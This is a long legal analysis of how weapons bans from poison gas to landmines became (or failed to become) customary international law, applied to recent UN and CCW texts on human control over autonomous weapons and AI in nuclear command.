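At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in wars between the parties and lapsed if a state that was not a party joined the war. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, thought it illogical to object to gas when navies were allowed to sink an ironclad at midnight and drown its crew.

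Germany did join the declaration, but in April 1915 its troops released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium. Germany's defenders argued that the declaration covered only projectiles, and this gas came from cylinders in the trenches. Britain and France condemned the attack and then used gas themselves. By 1918 all the main armies on the Western Front were firing gas shells, and a lawyer surveying practice that year would have found no custom against them.

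Governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. Its parties wanted the ban to be "universally accepted as a part of International Law". Many of them reserved the right to reply in kind, so for decades the protocol was in effect a promise not to use these weapons first. The United States ratified it only in 1975. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. The main belligerents in Europe had large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War and did not use them on the battlefield, but fear of retaliation explains their restraint at least as well as law does.

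In 1969 the General Assembly declared the use of chemical and biological weapons contrary to generally recognised rules of international law. One reason was that their effects are often uncontrollable, according to *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. The resolution passed by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted no because the resolution also covered the tear gas and herbicides it was using in Vietnam.

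The 1925 protocol covers use "in war", which left open whether a government could gas its own citizens during a rebellion. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of people, and reports of further attacks on Kurds followed that summer. Judges examined the world's reaction in 1995, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for crimes in prison camps before the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY. Tadić argued that the tribunal could not try war crimes committed in an internal conflict. The appeals judges had to decide how far custom had extended the laws of war to civil wars, and they used chemical weapons as one of their examples.

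The judges relied on what governments had said. Britain called the attack on Halabja a grave violation of the 1925 protocol and of humanitarian law. The German parliament rejected the argument that a state could use gas on its own territory simply because the protocol did not expressly forbid it. The US State Department told the press that gassing civilians would violate the customary law of internal conflicts. Iraq denied the charge and reaffirmed the protocol, and its foreign minister confirmed to the American secretary of state that the protocol also ruled out using gas inside Iraq. Turkey, several Arab governments and the Arab League accused Washington of a smear campaign, disputing the facts but not the law. The judges took no position on whether Iraq had used gas, but concluded that a general consensus had "undisputedly" emerged that the ban also covers internal conflicts.

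This is again the reasoning of the *Nicaragua* judgment, that a state confirms a rule by the way it excuses its conduct. The evidence is thinner than the word "undisputedly" suggests, because most of the condemnations came from Western governments. The ICTY also relied partly on deduction, calling it "preposterous" that a state could use against its own people weapons it may not use against foreigners. But nobody claimed a right to use gas then, and nobody has claimed one since. Syria's government also denied carrying out the sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, to which almost every state is now a party.

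In the Tadić decision, the judges said that only the general essence of the rules on international wars, not their detail, had passed into the law of civil wars. This limit matters for anyone who hopes to extend an old rule to a new setting.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the parties to the CCW, the UN convention on particular conventional weapons, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban, presents it as a precedent for prohibiting a weapon before anyone has used it. But a Chinese company was already offering a portable blinding laser for sale, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser. The Pentagon changed its policy only weeks before the vote.

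Custom is hard to prove when nobody breaks the rule. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, a Red Cross lawyer, argues that states support the laser ban by continuing not to use such weapons, though he concedes that this abstention, "which occurs every day in every conflict", is hard to quantify (Henckaerts 2007). His paper, *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, defends a study that lists the ban as custom. Parties to the protocol may be abstaining only because the treaty binds them. But at least two military powers could have fielded these lasers and chose not to, which supports his argument.

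Armies also give up little by following the ban on blinding lasers. They can still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs and damage equipment, and the ban does not cover accidental blinding. Human Rights Watch notes that blinding lasers are a much narrower class than autonomous weapons.

### Outer space and "instant custom"

In October 1957 the Soviet Union's first satellite, Sputnik, passed over dozens of countries without their permission. A state may exclude foreign aircraft from its airspace, but no government protested against Sputnik or the American satellites that followed. Both superpowers wanted to keep the freedom to fly satellites over other countries. In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles: all states are free to explore space, nobody can claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other part of it, and states are responsible for what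 their nationals do there. The Outer Space Treaty made these principles binding on its parties in 1967.

Bin Cheng, who taught law in London, asked in a 1965 article whether such resolutions could be "instant" customary law. He reasoned that international law has no legislature, so a rule binds states because they recognise it as binding, and practice is only one way to show that recognition. If all states made their recognition plain at once, for example in a unanimous vote, the rule would exist from that moment. *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later* (Mejía-Lemos, 2015) points out that Cheng concluded the space resolutions were not binding, though he is often remembered as saying they had created instant custom. He thought the ban on claiming celestial bodies might become custom in time, if states including both superpowers upheld it.

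Critics usually object to the speed of instant custom. Robert Jennings, a former president of the ICJ, called it "the ultimate contradiction in terms", and the International Law Commission rejected it by name in 2018. Mejía-Lemos thinks the theory's more important claim is that custom has only one element, opinio juris, and argues that the way states and courts identify custom does not support this. There is also a practical reason to require state practice, because it is hard to tell whether governments meant their votes for a rule until someone has to give something up under it.

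Cheng's theory is not needed to explain how the space principles became custom, because state practice came before the declaration and continued after it. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the stretch of orbit above them where satellites appear to stand still, and other states refused to recognise the claim. The two states that could reach space in 1963 had also voted for limits on themselves.

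Later space resolutions have been less successful. For example, Western states opposed the Assembly's 1982 principles on television broadcasting by satellite, which passed but have not become custom. Lee and Freeland (2003), in *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law*, describe the legal effect of the Assembly's space declarations as still somewhat controversial. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025), efforts to make customary law for space have produced no coherent set of norms that states widely accept as binding.

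### Bombing from the air

The Hague conference of 1899 also banned the dropping of projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", but only for five years. Delegates had first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army officer, persuaded them to limit it, arguing that balloons could not yet hit a chosen target but better aircraft might do so and shorten wars. In 1907 states renewed the ban until the end of a third peace conference, which never met. Britain and the United States signed, but Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. The ban has therefore never formally expired, but it has had no influence on air forces. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

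Lawyers from six countries drafted a fuller code of air warfare at The Hague in 1923. It prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives. No government ratified it, although several endorsed its main ideas. In June 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told parliament that deliberate attacks on civilians from the air violated international law, and that September the League of Nations Assembly unanimously adopted the same principle. A lawyer could have made a good case for custom in 1938 from statements alone. Within a few years both sides in the Second World War were burning cities from the air, and the Allied prosecutors at Nuremberg did not pursue the subject.

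In 1963 a Tokyo court used the 1923 draft rules on air warfare as an authoritative guide, though not as law, when it held that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were illegal. In 1977 states wrote the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and almost everyone now accepts that duty as custom. A limit on aerial bombing eventually succeeded where a ban had failed, but only after a war in which bombing without that limit had killed hundreds of thousands of people.

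### Submarines and the Dönitz judgment

Under the London treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936, submarines had to follow the rules for surface warships. They could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Nearly fifty states, including Germany, accepted this rule. It was exceptionally hard to follow, because a submarine loses its main protection when it surfaces and has no room for survivors.

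Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War. Britain armed its merchant ships, told them to ram submarines, and in May 1940 ordered its own submarines to sink all ships on sight in the waters between Denmark and Norway. The United States began unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific on the first day of its war with Japan.

In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal declined to hold Karl Dönitz, the admiral who commanded Germany's submarines, guilty for attacking armed British merchant ships. It found that he had violated the 1936 protocol by sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones. But because of the British order, and because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed in writing that his own submarines also sank ships without warning, the judges did not count these breaches in the sentence. Dönitz served ten years for other crimes.

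Lawyers still disagree about how much of the rule survived the judgment. The tribunal upheld it, and naval manuals still repeat it in some form. But it gives merchant crews very little protection, because the strongest navies all broke it and the tribunal declined to punish the breaches.

### Mines and cluster munitions

By the mid-1990s the CCW had produced only modest limits on anti-personnel mines, because its members decide by consensus. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. The parties have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), published by the news site Global Rift. The treaty bans mines that a person sets off by approaching or touching them, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch cites this distinction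 as a precedent for requiring human control over weapons.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but American conduct came close to compliance for about two decades. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States produced no new mines, used them in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Washington had always described this restraint as policy rather than legal duty, so no state could complain of a legal wrong when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ended it in December 2025 by changing the policy and lifting the geographic limits on using mines.

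Five of Russia's neighbours also left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each exit took effect six months after notice, the last on 20 February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

The withdrawals are strong evidence against a customary ban. A state cannot leave custom by giving notice, so these governments must have believed that only the treaty bound them. The remaining parties expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback, but governments usually use stronger language about preparations to break the law. They were firmer with Ukraine, which announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war. They replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but that objection rests on the treaty and does not show that states outside it are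 bound.

In 2005 the Red Cross study that Henckaerts defended found that custom did not generally ban anti-personnel mines but did require particular care to limit their indiscriminate effects. According to the study, an obligation to eliminate the mines was emerging, but it has not become custom since. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, reported widespread use by Russia and Myanmar. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives a figure of at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest since 2020.

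Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans them, in Dublin in 2008, and it has 124 member countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). Lithuania's withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The treaty's presidency called this unprecedented in its *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal* (2025). Poland's prime minister said the next day that his country was considering withdrawal too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons in their war, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine since 2023.

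### Voluntary norms for cyberspace

In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, which they labelled voluntary and non-binding. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. On the same day, hackers cut the electricity to more than 200,000 people in western Ukraine. Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

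States have repeated the norms several times since, still calling them non-binding. In a 2021 statement on international law in cyberspace, Britain said that because states had called the duty not to let others misuse their territory a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough practice to establish it as custom in cyberspace. The Netherlands takes the opposite view, but it derives the duty from the older general rule that the ICJ applied in 1949 and gets no support from the voluntary text, which is the best evidence for the British argument.

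Governments have also been slow to say what they think the law is. In *State Opinio Juris and International Humanitarian Law Pluralism*, Schmitt and Watts (2015) complained that states had almost stopped expressing opinio juris on the law of war, and warned that scholars, campaigners and courts would shape the rules instead. Dozens of states have since published their views on cyber operations, so the complaint is less fair now. But when governments blame one another for particular cyberattacks, they still seldom say which rule the attacker broke.

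### The Red Cross study and the American reply

Schmitt and Watts considered the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) the most influential body in this field. In 1995, states asked it to report on which rules of humanitarian law were custom. Its president presented the study on 17 March 2005, according to MacLaren and Schwendimann's *An Exercise in the Development of International Law*. The study contains 161 rules, each with the practice behind it. It drew on 47 country reports and the ICRC's archives on about forty recent conflicts, according to a summary from Chatham House, a London policy institute. The ICRC (1995) had planned to count all forms of practice, including military manuals, legislation, public statements and resolutions as well as conduct in battle.

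The US government objected to the study in a letter of November 2006, published in the ICRC's journal as *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (Bellinger and Haynes, 2007). John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, accepted that many of the study's rules were law but rejected its method. They wrote that it relied too much on manuals and non-binding resolutions and too little on what armies did in actual operations. A manual often repeats a treaty that already binds the state, or sets a policy that goes further than the law. They also objected that the study inferred opinio juris from dense practice without proving it separately, and gave too little weight to the states with the most experience of war.

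One of Bellinger and Haynes's examples was the study's Rule 78, which prohibits the use against people of bullets that explode inside the body. The study traces the ban to the St Petersburg declaration of 1868. Bellinger and Haynes agreed that bullets designed to do this are illegal, but pointed out that fewer than half the states of the time had joined the declaration, and that aircraft had fired explosive rounds at troops in every conflict since the First World War. The study cited eleven military manuals, but they thought only six contained an unqualified ban. Its only battlefield example was an accusation by the Yugoslav army against Slovene forces.

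The study cited recent wars as evidence that states complied with the rule against severe environmental damage in war. The Americans replied that none of those wars had caused damage on the scale the rule prohibits, so the wars were not evidence that anyone felt bound by it. The same criticism applies to any ban that nobody has yet had much reason to break.

Henckaerts answered that operations alone cannot reveal the law. Armies bomb both military bases and civilians, and only the reactions of governments show that bombing civilians is a violation. A single manual may stand for thousands of decisions, because soldiers mostly do what they were trained to do. The amount of practice also depends on the subject. Few incidents involve the white flag of truce, yet nobody doubts the rule that protects it. He wrote that resolutions were never the deciding factor. For example, the study found no rule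 on returning the remains of the dead in civil wars, despite the resolutions, because practice was inconsistent.

In 2018 the International Law Commission agreed with the ICRC that statements and manuals count as practice, and with the Americans that practice and acceptance as law must each be proved separately. The judges in Tadić had already given a good reason for caution about evidence from military operations, because outsiders can rarely find out what troops are doing in the field and the parties often mislead them. Insisting on such evidence would also let the countries that fight most largely decide the law. But the history of air warfare supports the American emphasis on operations, because the statements of 1938 were clear and practically worthless.

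### What the successes had in common

The strongest military powers had their own reasons to accept the rules on gas, lasers and space. Gas is hard to control and its use provokes retaliation, blinding lasers offered little that other weapons did not, and both superpowers wanted their satellites to pass over other countries. Bombers and submarines offered advantages that armies and navies could not get any other way, and states stopped following the rules against them as soon as those advantages mattered. Finland and Poland considered mines dispensable until Russia invaded Ukraine. It is therefore hard to say how much of the rules' success is due to the law, since states may follow a rule only because it requires them to give up little.

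Governments accused of breaking the rules that became custom tended to deny it. Iraq and Syria said they had not used gas, whereas a government that lays mines today can reply that it is not a party to the treaty banning them.

States also described the rules that became custom as law. The 1925 protocol was meant to become part of international law for everyone, and the American delegate said in 1963 that the space principles reflected the law as UN members accepted it. All the major powers support the cyber norms, and states have repeated them for a decade, but the states that wrote them called them voluntary.

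None of the three rules that became custom rests on a declaration alone. The laser rule began with a treaty, and the gas rule gained one partway through its development. The space declaration followed six years of unopposed satellite flights, and a treaty came just over three years later.

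## What have states declared about human control over force?

Since 2014, governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves once activated. Most of these discussions take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 member states can block a decision. Since 2023, governments have also agreed on texts about military AI at a series of summits and at the UN General Assembly in New York. Nearly all of these texts include some human role in the use of force, but they differ considerably on what that role is, and the governments supporting them have changed from year to year.

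### The Geneva texts of 2019 and 2023

In November 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles drafted by a group of government experts. They agreed that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully" to all weapons, including autonomous ones, and that human responsibility for decisions on using weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under another principle, "human-machine interaction" "should ensure" that states use autonomous weapons lawfully. How much interaction this takes depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

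None of the principles requires human control. The word "control" appears only in a reference to a responsible chain of human command and control, which is a standard term for military hierarchy. The word "must" applies to responsibility, and people can be responsible for things they do not control. For example, a commander who sends out a weapon to hunt for tanks by itself for a week may be responsible for everything it hits without controlling any individual attack.

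The experts went further in May 2023, in a report that again needed the consent of Russia, China and the United States. They agreed that control over such weapons "is needed to uphold compliance with international law", and that states "should", "when necessary", limit the types of target, restrict how long and over what area the weapon operates, and train the people who use it. An army could apply these measures, but the experts only recommended them, and they treated control as a means of obeying older rules on targeting.

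Regional groups have gone further. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean countries called for a treaty on autonomous weapons in February 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). Their communiqué, from a meeting in Belén, Costa Rica, described "meaningful human control" as paramount. None of these countries is a leading developer of autonomous weapons, so they gave up little by endorsing the phrase.

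### The American declaration and the summits

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it accept that armed forces should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage in November. Almost sixty states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. The United States has always described it as non-binding.

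The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. In The Hague in February 2023, about sixty governments, including the United States and China, promised to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when they use military AI. The text from the Seoul summit of September 2024 is firmer, calling for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. It also contains the passage on nuclear weapons that the United States had removed from its own declaration. About sixty governments, including the United States, endorsed the Seoul text, but China declined.

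At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final declaration, which affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign, but Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine did, all of which have armies with a serious interest in the technology. A lawyer citing the summits as evidence of a growing legal conviction would still have to explain why support fell by nearly half in seventeen months.

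### The General Assembly votes

All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, so its resolutions are the best record of what governments worldwide will support. Members vote twice on each text on weapons. The first vote is in the autumn, in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member. The second is some weeks later, in the full Assembly, or plenary, and only that vote adopts the resolution. Campaigners and journalists often quote the committee figures because they come first. Each set of three figures in the table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

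| Subject and year | First Committee | Plenary | Votes against in plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163 in favour | — | — |
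| Military AI, 2024 | 165-2-6 | 159-2-5 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, 2025 | 163-5-5 | 167-5-5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115-8-44 | 118-9-44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

Austria and more than forty other states proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. In it, the Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, according to *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. The second resolution led to two days of talks in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. In the third, the Assembly only encouraged states to "conduct further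 exchanges".

The Assembly's wording on a binding treaty also softened. In 2024 it noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them. He had wanted a treaty by 2026, which was hardly realistic by then. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands co-sponsored the 2023 text but not the next two.

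Several states changed their votes between 2023 and 2025, which the totals do not show. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against the one of 2025. Israel went from abstaining to voting no. India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024, and was not among the states that opposed the text or abstained in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) names the fifteen states that abstained in 2024, which also included Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists none of those five among the states that voted no or abstained in 2025. China abstained and Russia voted no in all three years.

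Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states voted in favour in committee on 29 October 2026, in the fourth year. That is about as many as in 2023, so three years of repetition have changed the total little. Plenary votes on this subject have taken place in December.

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject of their summits to the Assembly, in a resolution on military AI in general. In the 2024 version, the Assembly affirmed that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI, which no state could dispute or breach. When the sponsors introduced the 2025 version, they told the committee, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The main addition was three days of informal talks in Geneva. Even so, the United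 States voted against this version after voting for the 2024 text. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation saw it as a first step towards global control of AI. Klare gives the committee vote as 166-5-5, but the vote-by-vote list in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives 163-5-5.

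### Nuclear command

Mexico and other states proposed the first resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025. It concerns the systems leaders use to learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to their nuclear forces. In it, the UN General Assembly "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated, whether or not the systems include AI. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text.

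This language is much stronger than anything in the resolutions on autonomous weapons, and it met much more resistance. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the text: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it. There were 44 abstentions, more than three times as many as any other AI text received in committee.

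Yet several of these governments had already promised what the resolution seems to demand. In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The American nuclear strategy published later that year contained a similar commitment to keep a human "in the loop". In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both governments' official summaries said the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not sign an agreement to that effect.

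A government can vote against the 2025 resolution without contradicting the 2022 promise, because the promise covers actions and decisions, whereas the resolution covers whole systems. For example, a satellite network might use machine learning to spot missile launches, with officers checking each alert before it reaches the president. That probably satisfies the promise, but it is less clear that anyone exercises "control and oversight" over the part of the system that determines what counts as a launch. The resolution also includes the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, over which the nuclear powers and most of the Assembly have long disagreed.

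For custom, the wording of the promise matters at least as much as the votes. Britain, France and the United States introduced it as "consistent with long-standing policy". They were describing what they choose to do, much as Washington used to describe its restraint on landmines. The no votes also suggest a policy choice rather than a legal duty. All nine nuclear-armed states may well keep people in charge of a launch for as long as the weapons exist, because none of them wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But that would be a general practice without much evidence that states accept it as law.

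On 4 December 2026, the 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to stay under human control because of the risks of AI, as Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reported from New York. No nuclear-armed state attended their conference.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In 2023, the CCW's members asked their expert group to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty, a declaration or something else. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text after each session. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. A year later, more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements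 work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Drafts from 2024 and 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. The United States has long preferred the term "human judgement", while most of the states that want a treaty speak of control. An officer who decides that an area contains only enemy vehicles and releases a weapon there exercises judgement, but control might also require that the officer can follow the weapon and call it back.

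The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's statement to the review conference's preparatory committee (United Nations, 2026, transcript). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) said that 128 countries had agreed on the text. Those 128 countries are the entire membership of the CCW, and consensus means that none of them objected, not that they all actively supported every line.

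The group's most tangible achievement is a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. In the December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts provisionally characterised it as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A weapon must do all three, so one that attacks a target a person has already identified may fall outside the description. The experts also put in brackets an opening phrase that would confine the description to the CCW and to this one set of elements, and they noted that nothing was agreed until everything was. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal commentary on the group's report, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" The description is useful to negotiators, but given these caveats it would not be safe to treat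 it as the settled meaning of the term in international law.

The CCW's review conference, held about every five years, then had to decide what to do with the report. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. CCW protocols are treaties, like the one on blinding lasers. Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November 2026. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding text in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

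Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed. By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon the text on the screen referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain. That night the term became a plain protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past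 three both had been removed.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they have until 2028 to do it. They have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Løvold thinks states that are serious about rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

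The decision is procedural, so it is not direct evidence for or against a legal duty of human control. The drafting history is more revealing, because at least one major military power would not commit even to negotiating new limits. That state may still accept existing limits, but its refusal makes it very hard to argue that an emerging rule crystallised in the CCW texts.

### Weighing one resolution

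The Assembly adopted Resolution 80/57, its third on autonomous weapons, on 1 December 2025. The resolution is a good test of how much these texts can prove because it is recent, it had large support, and its voting record is unusually detailed.

In the preamble, the Assembly affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, "applies in relation to autonomous weapons systems" (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025)). This is a statement about existing law, the kind of wording judges look for. The Assembly also stressed that "the role of humans in the use of force" is important for ensuring that states obey the law and that someone is accountable for what happens. It did not say that the law requires this role or what the role consists of. In the operative paragraphs, which concern diplomacy rather than military conduct,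 the Assembly called on the CCW's members to work towards completing the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations" and encouraged more discussion.

Resolution 80/57 contains no rule that a judge could apply to a particular drone. The judges in the Chagos case had a much more definite rule to work with, the right to self-determination in resolution 1514.

The votes support the same distinction. Several governments asked for separate votes on particular paragraphs, and Reaching Critical Will lists the results. In the plenary, the sentence affirming that international law applies passed by 147 votes to none, with nine abstentions. The third operative paragraph, the most contested of those voted on separately, passed by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions. The resolution as a whole passed by 164 to 6, with seven abstentions. So even governments that disliked the resolution did not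 vote against the proposition that the law covers these weapons.

The thirteen states that did not support the whole text include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Türkiye, all of which are investing heavily in autonomous weapons or the AI behind them. A rule on human control would affect their forces more than most. Britain and France, which also have advanced armed forces, were not among the thirteen. A court that weighed votes as the arbitrator did in the Texaco case would hesitate to treat the 164 votes in favour as general acceptance.

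Ten delegations explained their votes in committee, a large number for a text with so little content. The British delegation spoke for a group of states. Opponents' speeches affect whether they can block a rule or exempt themselves from it, and a supporter's speech can weaken its vote as evidence for the rule.

As part of a series, Resolution 80/57 is weaker evidence of custom than its predecessor. American reservations about the non-intervention declarations faded between 1965 and 1970, but American reservations about the autonomous weapons resolutions grew. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third, although the third asked for less. Abstentions fell from fifteen to seven, which somewhat strengthens the case for custom, but Israel, which abstained in 2024, voted against 80/57.

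Resolution 80/57 is therefore good evidence that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, which hardly any government disputes, but poor evidence of a separate legal duty to keep people in control. A lawyer arguing for that duty could cite the resolution's sentence on the role of humans as a sign that states care about the subject, but would need other evidence that states believe the duty exists and that their armies follow it.

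### Does asking for a treaty admit that there is no rule?

In the resolutions and the CCW drafts, governments also keep asking for a new treaty, which might count against custom. Human Rights Watch wrote in January 2024 that more than a hundred countries regard one as "necessary, urgent, and achievable". If international law already required human control, a treaty requiring it would seem unnecessary. The ICJ reasoned similarly in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

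The usual reply is that states often write treaties on rules that already bind them. In December 1946, the General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and, in the same resolution, asked for a draft convention on it. In 1951, soon after the convention came into force, the International Court of Justice said that its underlying principles bound states even without a treaty. Similarly, the Assembly asked for a convention against torture in 1977 and adopted it in 1984, and in between the American judges in *Filártiga* found that official torture already violated custom. Diplomats also negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention throughout the 1980s, and nobody took this as proof that using gas was lawful in the meantime.

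Governments had good reasons to want those treaties, because a treaty can add definitions, inspections, a duty to prosecute or a body to hear complaints, which custom does not easily supply. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors, while the older customary rule dealt with use. So how strongly a call for a treaty implies that no customary rule exists depends on what the treaty would add. The implication was much stronger in the nuclear case, because the Assembly wanted a convention prohibiting the conduct whose legality was in dispute.

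Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit weapons that nobody can use in accordance with humanitarian law. The second would regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. The first tier would mostly restate existing law, since using such weapons is already unlawful, so governments can ask for it without conceding that the law lacks such a rule. The second would add much that is new. Governments that ask for it are at least admitting that its details are not yet law, and those details make up most of what "human control" would mean in practice.

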